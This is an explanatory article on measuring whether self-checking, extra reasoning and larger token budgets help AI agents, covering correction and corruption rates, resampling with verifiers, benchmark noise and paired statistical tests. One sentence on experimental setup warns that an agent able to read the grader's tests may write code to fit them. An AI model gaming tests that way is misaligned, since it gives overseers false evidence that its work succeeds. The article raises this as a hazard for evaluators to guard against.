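# When self-checking and extra reasoning improve AI agents, and how to measure the effect

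## What self-checking and extra reasoning mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. At each step it calls a tool, such as a command line or a web browser, reads the result and decides what to do next, until it declares the task finished. Developers have two broad ways to improve an agent's work without training a new model. They can have it check its work before it stops, or let it think for longer and use more tokens, the words or pieces of words that providers count and bill for. These methods sometimes raise the success rate, but often they only raise the bill, and in some cases the agent abandons a correct answer. The outcome depends a good deal on what the developer adds, and "self-checking" can mean several different things.

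### One task from start to finish

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) illustrates self-checking with a small programming job. A web service needs its PostgreSQL database to be running before the service starts. The agent has to write a start-up script that tries to reach the database once a second, at an address stored in the service's settings. Once the database responds, the script should print a success message and run the command the user supplied.

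The agent reads the existing start-up files and sees that the service passes the whole address to a database library. It then writes a script that uses its own code to split the address into host, port and database name. The work looks complete, but the agent tests the script on an address that includes the port and gets an error that no database called "db:5432" exists. Its code had treated the host and port as the database name. The agent removes its parsing code, tests that the script's waiting loop works and that it launches the command, and stops.

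Luo and colleagues invented this run as an illustration, but they also include a real one that follows the same pattern. In the real run, an agent completed a proof that n + m = m + n in the proof assistant Coq and ran the compiler. The compiler rejected a line, so the agent rewrote that part and then compiled the proof successfully.

The trajectory is the full record of such a run, including the agent's reasoning, its commands and everything the terminal printed. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the prompt, passes commands to the terminal, feeds the output back and sets the limits. Under the definitions in Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and scaffold together. The same model may therefore check its work more often in one scaffold than in another.

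The grader is the test program, judge model or person that decides whether the run succeeded. A good grader checks the actual result rather than the agent's report of it. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say that it has booked a flight, and the grader checks the airline's database for a reservation. For the start-up script, a grader could launch the script, start the database a few seconds later, and check whether the command runs.

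So both the agent and the grader test the script. The agent chooses its own test and may choose badly. The grader's test defines success, and the agent normally never sees the result. To compare the two tests, Luo and colleagues find the first complete version of the work in each trajectory, which they call the candidate, rebuild it in a fresh environment and run the grader on it. In the Coq run, the candidate was wrong, the agent's check exposed the error, and the final version was right.

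### Six things a developer can add

When the faulty script is complete but untested, a developer who wants a better result has at least six options, only some of which give the agent new facts. Self-verification is any step in which the agent checks its own work before finishing. It is grounded if the agent gets new evidence and ungrounded if the agent only rereads and reasons.

The easiest option is to tell the agent to reread its script and look for mistakes. This is an ungrounded check because it adds no new information; the model already had the task, the start-up files and the script when it made the error. It can still work, because the bad parsing is visible in the script and finding a fault is a different task from avoiding one. But the model still has the same mistaken assumptions about address formats that led to the error.

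Running the script is a grounded check because the error about "db:5432" came from outside the model and did not depend on the model's confidence in the parser. An agent that answers factual questions does the equivalent when it opens a source. Luo and colleagues count only this kind of step as verification, so a remark in the trajectory that the work "looks correct" does not qualify. A grounded check can still miss a fault if the agent chooses the wrong test. If the agent had tried only addresses that its parser could handle, the script would have passed despite the fault.

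Experimenters sometimes tell the agent whether its work is actually right, which is called oracle feedback. This is the best evidence an agent could have, but it is rarely available in ordinary use.

A third option is to ask a second model. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied a simple form of this, in which the second model reads a problem and the first model's solution, reasons about them and returns "correct" or "incorrect". The second model may be a copy of the first, another model from the same family, or a model from a different company. If it only reads, it has no more information about the database than the first model had. Its blind spots may be different, which is useful, but its verdict is not new evidence about the script. A second agent with tools can gather such evidence. Anthropic has described a system for building whole applications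 over several hours, with one agent to plan, one to write the code and one to evaluate the result. Such an evaluator adds new evidence if it uses the application, but not if it only reads the code.

The developer can also have the agent write the script several times and keep one version. Drawing more samples produces more candidates but no evidence about any of them, so the result depends on how the developer chooses. For a question with a short answer, the developer can use a majority vote, for example by taking a number that seven out of ten attempts agree on. Voting is little use for scripts, since two good scripts rarely match line for line. Another method is to keep drawing until a checker accepts a script. Lu and colleagues tried this method with up to ten attempts per problem and kept the last attempt if the checker had rejected them all. The procedure remains ungrounded if the checker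 is a model that only reads the script, but running each script against a real database would ground it.

Reasoning effort is a setting that model providers offer, with levels such as "low" and "max", to control how much a model reasons before and between its actions. Longer reasoning adds no evidence by itself, but it may well lead an agent to run more tests, which do add evidence. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol on 77 everyday tasks, such as comparing products and planning trips. The model passed 29.87% of them at low effort and 45.45% at max. The two scores alone don't show whether the model reasoned better about the same facts or collected more of them.

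Finally, the token budget is the most text a run may read and write before the scaffold stops it. Raising it has no effect on an agent that would have stopped before reaching the limit. For an agent that does reach it, a larger budget mostly allows more steps, which bring in new evidence only if the agent uses them to look at something. The scaffold resends the accumulated record to the model at every turn, so the model soon reads far more than it writes. On the tasks used for a cost comparison, Luo and colleagues measured a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reading about 668,000 tokens and generating about 15,000 per successful run, over some 31 turns. Long jobs use far more, with attempts at the 20 software tasks in *SWE-Marathon* (2026) averaging 27.2 million tokens.

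Effort and budget can therefore each include a mix of rereading, testing and fresh attempts. Nobody sets the proportions, and only the trajectory shows which of these the agent did.

### Well-specified and fuzzy tasks

All of this assumes that the script is objectively right or wrong, which is clearly true for some tasks. For example, "Change the code so that these tests pass" is a well-specified task because it states the condition for success fully enough that a program or any competent judge will reach the same verdict. Anthropic's rule of thumb for a good test task is that two experts, working independently, would agree on pass or fail.

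A small omission can make a task miss that standard. Anthropic mentions an audit of one coding benchmark that found such a problem. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the grader checks one particular folder, an agent can write a correct script and still fail. The start-up script task could have the same problem if the grader accepted only one exact wording of the "success message".

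Other tasks are fuzzy at the core, meaning that competent judges can disagree about whether the result is good enough. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited 643 web-browsing tasks and found instructions such as "find a high-rated recipe". One judge may accept four stars, while another may want five or ask how many people voted. Another task in the collection avoids this problem by specifying a vegetarian lasagna with zucchini and at least a four-star rating. Judges can also disagree about where a task ends. If an agent is told to search for the latest preprints about quantum computing, one judge may consider the task finished once the agent has run the search, while another may expect it to pick out a paper and present it.

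The instruction "Write a useful report" is harder still, because adding a number won't fix it. Anthropic notes that what counts as comprehensive or well-sourced differs between a market scan, a check on a company before buying it, and a scientific review. Experts may also disagree within any one of these.

A task can have many right answers and still be well-specified, like a puzzle with several valid solutions that a program can check. *EverydayBench* applies this idea by fixing the criteria and leaving the answer open. In one of its tasks, the agent recommends one to three studio flats to rent. A program recomputes the monthly cost and compares it with the user's limit, and a second check tests whether the listing page supports the stated rent. A judge model scores the quality of the recommendation using a rubric, a written list of scoring criteria. Most, but not all, of this task is well-specified,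 which is probably typical of office work.

The difference matters for self-checking because an agent can only test its work against a standard it knows. It can build a reasonable approximation of the grader for the start-up script, but for the recipe it has to guess what the judge means by "high-rated", and it can't find that out by rereading the recipe.

### From Self-Refine to models that check unprompted

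Having a model improve its own work became popular in 2023. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a single model write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. It reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks, but the gains varied widely. The share of GPT-4's dialogue replies that judges preferred rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, while its score on school mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on its own mathematics was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) let an agent that had failed a task write itself a note on what had gone wrong and try again with the note in memory. This reached 91% on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, against 80% for GPT-4 without it. The way failures were detected depended on the task. For code, the agent ran unit tests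 that it had written itself, which is a grounded check. For HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the experimenters compared each attempt with the correct answer, which is oracle feedback.

Within the year, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) raised doubts in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, which reported that models failed to correct their own reasoning when the experimenters withheld the right answers. Developers then began to train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and some of the resulting models started to check themselves without being told to. Lu and colleagues searched model outputs for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from DeepSeek, against 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. Counting phrases is a crude measure, and reinforcement learning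 cannot be the whole explanation, since Qwen2.5 had some of it too. But agents also check their work through their actions. Luo and colleagues found that ten agents went on to run some external check in 99.53% of the trajectories with a complete candidate, although the scaffold's basic prompt contains no instruction to do so (the checks still missed many errors). So, unlike in 2023, an experimenter who adds "check your work" to a prompt today is mostly asking for a second check.

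### Benchmarks that recur

Most of the evidence on these interventions comes from a handful of benchmarks, that is, fixed sets of tasks with a grader attached.

- Terminal-Bench sets jobs for an agent at a command line, such as building a Linux kernel from source. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, each with an instruction, an isolated environment, a test suite and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026).
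- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects, graded by hidden tests. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it because of faulty tests and leaked solutions, as it explained in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).
- SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor, for which Deng and Da (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, collected 1,865 problems from 41 code repositories. OpenAI at first recommended it, then withdrew the recommendation in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken.
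- FrontierMath, from the research institute Epoch AI, holds hundreds of original research-level mathematics problems, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes it. Its top tier has 50 problems in the form of short research projects; with no limit on tokens, the system in *AI co-mathematician* (2026) solved 23 of the 48 that are not public.
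- Humanity's Last Exam is a set of about 2,500 expert-written questions across academic subjects, with short answers that a grader can compare with a key.
- HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health, and a judge model scores each reply against a rubric that physicians wrote.

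## The theory of when a check pays

Developers usually test a checking step by running a benchmark with and without it and comparing the agent's success rates. This measures only the net effect, so a step that fixes twelve failed tasks and breaks three that would have succeeded gets the same score as one that fixes nine and breaks none. The difference matters when the developer uses the step on other tasks or with a better model.

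### One added step

Suppose an agent gets 60 of 100 tasks right, and a new step then reviews each result and may change it. The correction rate, c, is the share of initially wrong results that the step makes right. The corruption rate, γ (gamma), is the share of initially right results that it makes wrong. If c is 0.30 and γ is 0.05, the step repairs 12 of the 40 wrong results and spoils 3 of the 60 right ones, so success rises from 60% to 69%. Writing p for the success rate before the step, the general form is:

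change in success rate = (1 − p)c − pγ

This condition is simple arithmetic, so it holds exactly for any set of tasks on which someone has counted both kinds of change. Reitich (2026) used it as the basis for a method of auditing AI systems in *Correction and Corruption*. Liu and Meng arrived at the same condition independently in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, where they call the two rates the "error correction rate" and the "error introduction rate".

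The step helps if (1 − p)c is larger than pγ, or equivalently if p < c/(c + γ). With the rates above, the break-even point is 0.30/0.35, or about 86%. An agent that starts at 95% is above that point, so the step would make it worse. At the same rates, out of 100 tasks, the step would repair 1.5 of the 5 wrong results and spoil 4.75 of the 95 right ones, lowering success to about 92%.

As the success rate rises, c must be larger relative to γ for a check to help. At a 75% success rate, c has to be more than three times γ, and at 95% more than nineteen times. Reitich notes that because c cannot exceed 1, any step with a corruption rate above 1/19 (about 5.3%) lowers a 95% success rate, even if it repairs every error.

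Published results often leave both rates unknown. When Huang, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its answers to 200 school mathematics problems, its score fell from 191 to 183. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so by Reitich's calculation the review spoiled between 8 and 17 right answers and repaired between zero and nine wrong ones. In a version with oracle feedback, the model never revised a right answer and its score rose to 195, so it must have corrected exactly four wrong answers.

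To show the two flows separately, Reitich had two small open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, solve the same 500 arithmetic problems. Each model then solved them again while able to see the other's worked solution.

| Model answering | Worked solution from | Right before | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers corrupted | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Mistral | 83.8% | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 | 67.4% |
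| Mistral | Llama 3.2 | 34.6% | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 | 85.2% |

The break-even point works out at about 59% for Llama and 93% for Mistral, so Llama started well above its own and Mistral far below. The obvious explanation is that Llama was better at arithmetic and Mistral's mistakes misled it, though the counts alone can't establish that. They do show that c and γ aren't fixed properties of a model, because swapping the roles changed both of them. (Neither model had an instruction to criticise anything, so this is a test of an added step in general and not of self-checking in particular.)

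### What the two rates consist of

For a step that rewrites only the results it has flagged, c is the share of errors it detects multiplied by the share of those it repairs. If it detects half of the errors and repairs 60% of those, c is 0.30. Similarly, γ is the false-alarm rate, or the share of right results the step flags, multiplied by the share of those that the rewrite damages. If the step flags 10% of right results and damages half of those, γ is 0.05. A rewrite does not always damage a right result, because the agent may work through the task again and reach the same answer.

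The split explains how a stricter check can make results worse. Suppose a developer rewords the prompt so that the agent looks harder for faults, which raises detection from 50% to 100% but also raises false alarms from 10% to 40%. The correction rate doubles to 0.60, the corruption rate quadruples to 0.20, and the break-even point drops from 86% to 75%. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks gains two percentage points from the original check but loses four from the stricter one.

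However, models do not always flag a result before they change it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2025) measured detection and correction separately for three models on a harder version of the same kind of school mathematics. The models detected between 10% and 82% of their errors, and detection rates did not predict correction rates. Claude detected only 10% of its errors but corrected 29%, so when told to revise, it must have changed some wrong answers without having identified them as wrong. The product therefore suits a step with an explicit trigger, such as a failed test, better than a general instruction to reconsider. All three models did worse when told where their error was, so better detection does not necessarily improve correction.

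The text a model reads while revising can also affect how often it breaks working programs. In another of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 wrote programs for 960 short Python tasks, and 357 passed their tests. Llama then revised each passing program under two conditions. With only the task and its own program in the prompt, it broke 28 (7.8%). With an additional helper text generated by Mistral, it broke 100 (28%), 83 of which had still passed after the revision without the helper text. The experiment included only working programs, so it measured γ alone, and the helper text might have helped Llama fix failing ones. Still, adding a second model's opinion to the prompt risks breaking programs that already work.

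### Repeated rounds

If one review helps, it is tempting to run several. After each round, the right results are those that were right and survived plus those that were wrong and got repaired:

new success rate = p(1 − γ) + (1 − p)c

At p = c/(c + γ), repairs and damage cancel, so the rate does not change. From any other rate, each round multiplies the distance to that point by 1 − c − γ, which is 0.65 in the running example. The break-even point for one round is therefore also the rate the agent approaches over many rounds, wherever it starts.

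| Rounds of review | Starting at 60% | Starting at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.8% |
| 2 | 74.9% | 89.6% |
| 3 | 78.7% | 88.3% |
| 5 | 82.7% | 86.8% |
| Limit | 85.7% | 85.7% |

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this formula and tested it on eight models and eight datasets, though not in every combination. They estimated both rates from a single round, and the predicted curve closely matched the measured accuracy over five rounds. They also gave Llama3-8B-Instruct different mixes of right and wrong first answers, setting its initial accuracy from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points, and it converged to the same final accuracy each time. On school mathematics, an "Are you sure?" prompt made the same model abandon right answers. This lowered the limit below its starting accuracy, so it got worse with every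 round. With oracle feedback, γ is zero and the limit is 100%. Yang and colleagues concluded that outside feedback is a more promising direction than further rounds of unaided review.

All of this assumes that c and γ stay the same from round to round. Yang and colleagues found them nearly constant for Llama3-8B-Instruct, but their set-up favoured that result because the model saw only its latest answer in each round. An agent normally keeps its whole record in context. Even without that record, the rates will change if some errors are harder to fix than others. Suppose half of the 40 wrong results each have a 60% chance of being repaired in each round and the other half have none. The first round repairs 12 of the 40, so c is 0.30. Of the 28 that remain, 20 cannot be repaired, so c falls to 0.17 in the second round.

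The same kind of sorting can affect right answers. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models got worse over successive rounds at recognising right answers still in the loop. A likely reason is that the easily recognised ones had already left. The process still corrected more answers than it made wrong.

Liu and Meng used the break-even condition as a rule for when to stop. Across seven models and three sets of reasoning questions, a corruption rate of about 0.5% separated the models that repeated review harmed from those it did not. o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini broke even, while GPT-5 was among those that lost accuracy. The 0.5% boundary won't hold everywhere, because in theory it depends on p and c. When Liu and Meng told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before revising, its corruption rate fell from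 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. (A 2% rate can lower accuracy by at most two points in one round, so the loss presumably built up over several.) Preventing corruption kept accuracy near its starting level, but a real gain would have needed a higher c.

### Rejecting answers and trying again

An agent can also use a check as a filter, drawing fresh answers until one passes. Because the agent doesn't edit rejected answers, the natural quantities here are how often the check accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, rather than c and γ.

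Suppose an agent is right half the time, and a check accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the check accepts 45 of the 50 right ones and 20 of the 50 wrong ones, so 45 of the 65 accepted answers, or 69.2%, are right. This is the success rate the agent will reach if it keeps trying until the check accepts an answer. Verifier gain is the difference between this rate and the original success rate, here about 19 points. Lu and colleagues proposed the measure in a study of 37 models. They found that it predicted the actual benefit of resampling better with ten attempts than with three, as expected if it describes the limit of many attempts.

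Writing a for the share of right answers accepted and b for the share of wrong ones, the gain is:

verifier gain = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b)

This is positive whenever a is larger than b. If tasks are equally difficult and attempts are independent, filtering therefore has no break-even success rate. Even a check slightly better than chance will help an agent that starts at 95% a little, and the check in the example would add 2.7 points. A review step that edits answers can do harm at that success rate because its repairs may be worse than a new attempt.

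Limiting the number of attempts lowers the success rate. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the exact rate for a system that submits nothing if the check rejects all N attempts. It is the success rate with unlimited attempts multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s is the share of answers the check accepts. In the example s is 0.65, and the success rate is 45% with one attempt, 61% with two, 66% with three and 69% with five. A single attempt does worse than no check, because the check rejects some right answers and the agent can't replace them. Attempts beyond the fifth add almost nothing, and only a better check could raise the success rate above 69%.

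An accepted answer is less likely to be right when the task is hard. If the agent is right only 5% of the time, only about 11% of the answers that pass the same check are right. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern when human experts re-marked answers that had passed a practical checker. The more attempts a problem had needed before an answer passed, the more often that answer was wrong. An answer accepted after many rejections therefore deserves less trust than one accepted on the first try, because the rejections are evidence that the task is hard.

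Averages over many tasks can hide this. Suppose an agent always gets the easy half of a benchmark right and the hard half wrong, and a check accepts every answer to the easy half and none to the hard half. Verifier gain over the whole benchmark is 50 points, but resampling gains nothing because the agent never produces a right answer on the hard tasks. Real benchmarks have a milder form of this problem. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

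Checks also fail unevenly across tasks. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs that models had written to check agents' work, and between 88% and 96% of the wrongful rejections came from programs that rejected everything on their task. A check that accepts 90% of right answers on average could therefore work on nine tasks and reject every attempt on the tenth, however often the agent tries.

Asking the checker several times and taking a majority vote doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose that in the running example the check has a 90% chance of accepting any right answer each time. Half of the wrong answers are plausible and pass 70% of the time, while the other half pass only 10% of the time, so the average is still 40%. With enough votes, the check accepts all the right answers but also all the plausible wrong ones, and the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 69% to 67%.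 Iyengar proved that, in general, voting lowers this share if it raises the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. Real judge models met this condition on one set of mathematics problems but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the mathematics set, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of eight judges.

### The gap between generating and verifying

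Filtering with the agent's own model rests on the idea that judging an answer is easier than producing one. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this with the generation-verification gap, which is a model's expected score after a verifier has filtered or reweighted its answers, minus its expected score before. When the verifier only accepts or rejects answers, the gap is nearly the same as verifier gain, except that the filter works on the answers to each question separately, so a check that only recognises easy questions does not increase the gap. The paper also defines a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement, since a model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point.

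They drew 128 answers per question from several families of models and had each model judge its own. On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every size of Qwen-2, even though the largest got 41% of them right. A model that doesn't know a fact has little to check it against. On small 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained anything, even though checking a finished grid is far easier than filling one in. Qwen-2 72B went from 8.8% to about 26%, while the smaller versions of Qwen-2 stayed about the same. So even a task that is easy to verify in principle needs a model that can do the verification.

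These were base models from 2024 and earlier, without the later training that taught models to check themselves as they work. Newer models still fall well short of perfect selection. *The Self-Verification Cliff* gave GPT-5.4-mini eight attempts at each of 86 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. At least one attempt was right on 54.7% of the problems, but the model picked a right answer on only 41.9%. GPT-5.4-mini got 36% of the improvement over a single attempt that a perfect selector would have achieved, and Gemini-3.5-flash got 43%.

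### Difficulty, cost and causes

The formulas describe tasks that someone has already measured. To decide whether to use a check on future tasks, a developer has to assume that the rates will carry over. Reitich tested this by estimating c and γ on two batches of arithmetic problems and predicting accuracy on a third. When Mistral was given Llama's solutions, the prediction was off by less than one percentage point on average. When he reweighted the third batch to contain problems of only one level of complexity, the average error grew to 7.1 points. A developer who measures a check on easy tickets and deploys it on hard ones should expect errors of that larger kind. Using separate rates for each level cut the error to 3.8 points, but outside synthetic arithmetic, tasks rarely come with a difficulty label. On ordinary school mathematics problems, Reitich tried six visible features, such as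 length and the count of numbers, but they separated the rates only weakly.

Agents complicate the theory because their steps come in sequence. Reitich added a third model, Qwen 2.5, at the end of the chain to verify and fix Mistral's revised answers, then combined the rates of the two steps to predict the final accuracy on a new batch of problems. The predictions were off by 12 points on small systems of equations and 11 points on the most complex arithmetic. Using separate rates for each group of problems reduced those errors to about 2 and 6 points.

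The break-even condition also leaves out cost. If the step in the running example costs ten cents per task, an agent that starts at 60% gains nine successes per hundred tasks for $10, or $1.11 each. An agent that starts at 80% gains two, at $5 each, and above 86% the developer pays for a step that lowers the success rate. The same money could buy more attempts. Iyengar fixes a budget and estimates, from a small sample of labelled tasks, how to divide it between attempts and checks. On unseen tasks, the chosen division came within 0.8 points of the best one in hindsight, while every fixed rule he tried, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

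Finally, the algebra takes the two rates as given, but seemingly incidental details can affect them. Reitich found that when Qwen 2.5 chose among four candidate answers to a mathematics problem, shuffling their order raised the correction rate from about 0.26 to 0.35 and the corruption rate from 0.02 to 0.08. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) discusses Tsui's finding that models often correct a mistake if the prompt attributes it to someone else but miss the identical mistake in their own output. Fourteen open models showed this pattern 64.5% of the time on average, and adding the single word "Wait" removed most of the effect. In such cases a low c reflects a habit more than an inability, and a developer may be able to change that habit with little effort.

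Other causes will be harder to remove. Li found that GPT-3.5, which was right on 66% of the problems, corrected 26.8% of its errors, while DeepSeek, which was right on 94%, corrected only 16.7%. DeepSeek made only about 30 errors, so its rate rests on roughly five corrections and is weak evidence by itself. But Song and colleagues also found that a fixed verifier helped less as the model producing the answers got larger. Stronger models seem to make fewer mistakes that are easy to catch. If so, a better model raises p and lowers c at the same time, and a check that used to help can become harmful unless its corruption rate also falls.

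## How to test for an effect when a program can grade the result

The correction and corruption rates have to come from an experiment. For example, a developer might want to know whether a bug-fixing agent would succeed more often if it had to rerun the project's tests before finishing. A program can grade every fix, so what counts as success is not in dispute. But the developer can still easily mistake luck, or the benefit of extra tokens, for the benefit of the check.

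### Setting up the comparison

The developer should run the agent on the same tasks with and without the added step. Tasks that are hard for one version are usually hard for the other, so comparing results task by task removes much of the variation. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates how much this helps on HumanEval, which has 164 exercises. If two models each get about half of the exercises right, an unpaired analysis needs a difference of 11 percentage points to make chance an unlikely explanation. A paired analysis needs 8 points, or 2 to 4 if the results are averaged over many runs of each exercise.

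Everything except the step being tested should stay the same, including the machine. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six different limits on memory and processing power. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the recommended limits strictly enforced. Raising the limits to about three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes. Raising them further let the agent solve more tasks, because it could install large packages and run test suites that need a lot of memory. A tight limit could therefore hide the benefit of an added check if the check needs to run such a test suite. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench later used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, though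 it did not measure this. Alternating runs with and without the step is therefore safer than doing all of one kind on Monday and all of the other on Tuesday.

In the runs that include the step, the developer saves a copy of the work just before the step begins and another when the agent stops, then grades both to see what the step fixed and what it broke. Reitich adds that the developer must grade both copies by the same pass-or-fail rule, and that both grades must assess the work itself. If the second grade is only the checker's opinion, the comparison instead measures how well the checker judges. The runs without the step are still necessary, because an agent that expects a check may write a different first version.

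The agent must not see the grader's tests or verdicts in either condition. If the tests are in a folder it can read, the added step may lead it to find them and write code to fit them.

The log should also record whether the step ever ran. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) tested Reflexion, in which a model retries only if it judges its answer wrong. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, judged its answers to all 300 questions right and never retried, so its score can't be used to measure the effect of retrying. A step can also raise the score just by rewriting a correct answer in a form that the grader can read. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) warns that such format repair can be mistaken for self-correction in small and mid-sized models, so it makes sense to count unreadable answers separately.

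### Four measures of success and cost

The simplest measure is the average success rate over all runs, or pass@1. With several runs per task, the developer can also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs. Its pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and its pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%.

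That calculation assumes that all tasks are equally hard. If the agent always solves half of the tasks and has a 50% chance of solving each of the others on any run, it also averages 75%, but pass^3 is 56% and pass@3 is 94%. The developer should therefore calculate both measures for each task and then average each measure across tasks. If the agent solved a task in three of five runs, nine of the ten possible pairs of runs contain at least one success and three contain two, so pass@2 for that task is 90% and pass^2 is 30%.

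The first measure shows whether the agent can solve a task at all, given several attempts and a reliable way to pick the good one, and the second shows whether a user can count on it every time. The gap between them is often wide. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. One, DeepSWE-preview, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. In principle, a check that made this agent consistent could raise its average success rate to about 53% without helping it solve any new tasks.

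Cost per solved task is the total cost of all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successes. In the previous section's example, a ten-cent review raised the successes per 100 tasks from 60 to 69, at a cost of $1.11 per extra success. If the agent costs 50 cents per task without the review, adding the review only raises the cost per solved task from $0.83 to $0.87. But whether the review is worth buying depends on the marginal cost of $1.11.

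*What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with search tools on questions from HotPotQA. The plain agent got 38.3% right and used about 24,000 tokens per right answer. With Reflexion, it got 46.0% right and used about 101,000 tokens per right answer. Dividing the extra tokens by the extra right answers gives roughly 486,000 tokens for each additional right answer. On school mathematics, a single review of the finished run used only about 10,000 tokens per additional right answer.

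Finally, the developer can plot the number of tasks solved against the token limit per task. Suppose the plain agent solves three of five tasks, using 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 tokens, and the agent with the check solves four, using 35,000, 50,000, 60,000 and 90,000. At a limit of 40,000 tokens, the plain agent solves three tasks and the agent with the check solves one. At 60,000 they both solve three, and at 100,000 the agent with the check solves four and the plain agent three. The plot shows which version to use at a given limit, which a single score cannot show.

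Drawing such a curve from the logs of runs without a limit takes little effort, but an agent that knows its limit may work differently. Simhadri drew curves for a total budget shared by all tasks and counted the tasks that used the least of it first. This makes every method look better than it would in practice, since nobody knows beforehand which tasks those will be.

### How chance imitates an effect

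Suppose the added step does nothing, and every task has a 70% chance of success with or without it. If you run each task once each way, it has a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) of succeeding only without the step and the same chance of succeeding only with it. So on average, 42% of the tasks will change verdict by chance alone. On 100 tasks, the gains and losses will average 21 each, but they will rarely be equal. In nearly a third of such experiments, the two scores will differ by seven points or more.

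On real benchmarks, fewer tasks usually change verdict between runs, because the benchmarks include tasks that an agent nearly always or nearly never solves. Wang compared many pairs of models and found a rule of thumb which implies that about 21% of tasks, half the figure above, would change verdict between two equally good models that each solve 70%. With 500 tasks, about 52 of the 150 failures would become successes and about 52 of the 350 successes would become failures. A developer who attributed these changes to the step would report a correction rate of 35% and a corruption rate of 15% for a step that does nothing. Grading the work just before and just after the step in the same run avoids this problem, because the result can't change if the step leaves the work alone.

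Trying the new step only on the tasks that failed can overstate its effect. By the same numbers, about a third of those tasks would succeed on a second run without the new step.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how large this noise is for agents. Across 60,000 runs with three models and two scaffolds, the best and worst of ten identical evaluations differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, but setting it to zero did not help much, because the servers' arithmetic still varies slightly. In one case, two runs of the same model had identical reasoning for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and fixed the bug.

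An agent's score can stay steady even when it solves a somewhat different set of tasks on each run. *SWE-agent* (2024) ran its agent six times on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug reports. The agent solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks on each run, but it solved 32.7% of them at least once across the six runs.

### Testing gains against losses

McNemar's test asks whether the gains outnumber the losses by more than chance would explain. Here are invented results for one run of each version on 500 fairly stable tasks:

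| | Solved with the step | Failed with the step |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without the step | 323 | 27 |
| Failed without the step | 40 | 110 |

The success rate rises from 70.0% to 72.6%. The test ignores the 433 tasks with the same verdict in both runs, because they don't show which version is better. If the step had no effect, each of the other 67 would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 27 would occur about 14% of the time. That is well above the usual threshold of 5%, so the result is not significant, though a split of 43 to 24 would have been.

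A quick approximation is to divide the difference between gains and losses by the square root of their sum. Here the result is 13/√67, or about 1.6, which is below the roughly 2 needed for significance. If the same 13-task improvement had come from 15 gains and 2 losses, chance would produce a difference that large only about 0.2% of the time. Two experiments with identical scores can therefore deserve very different degrees of trust, and telling them apart requires the task-by-task results.

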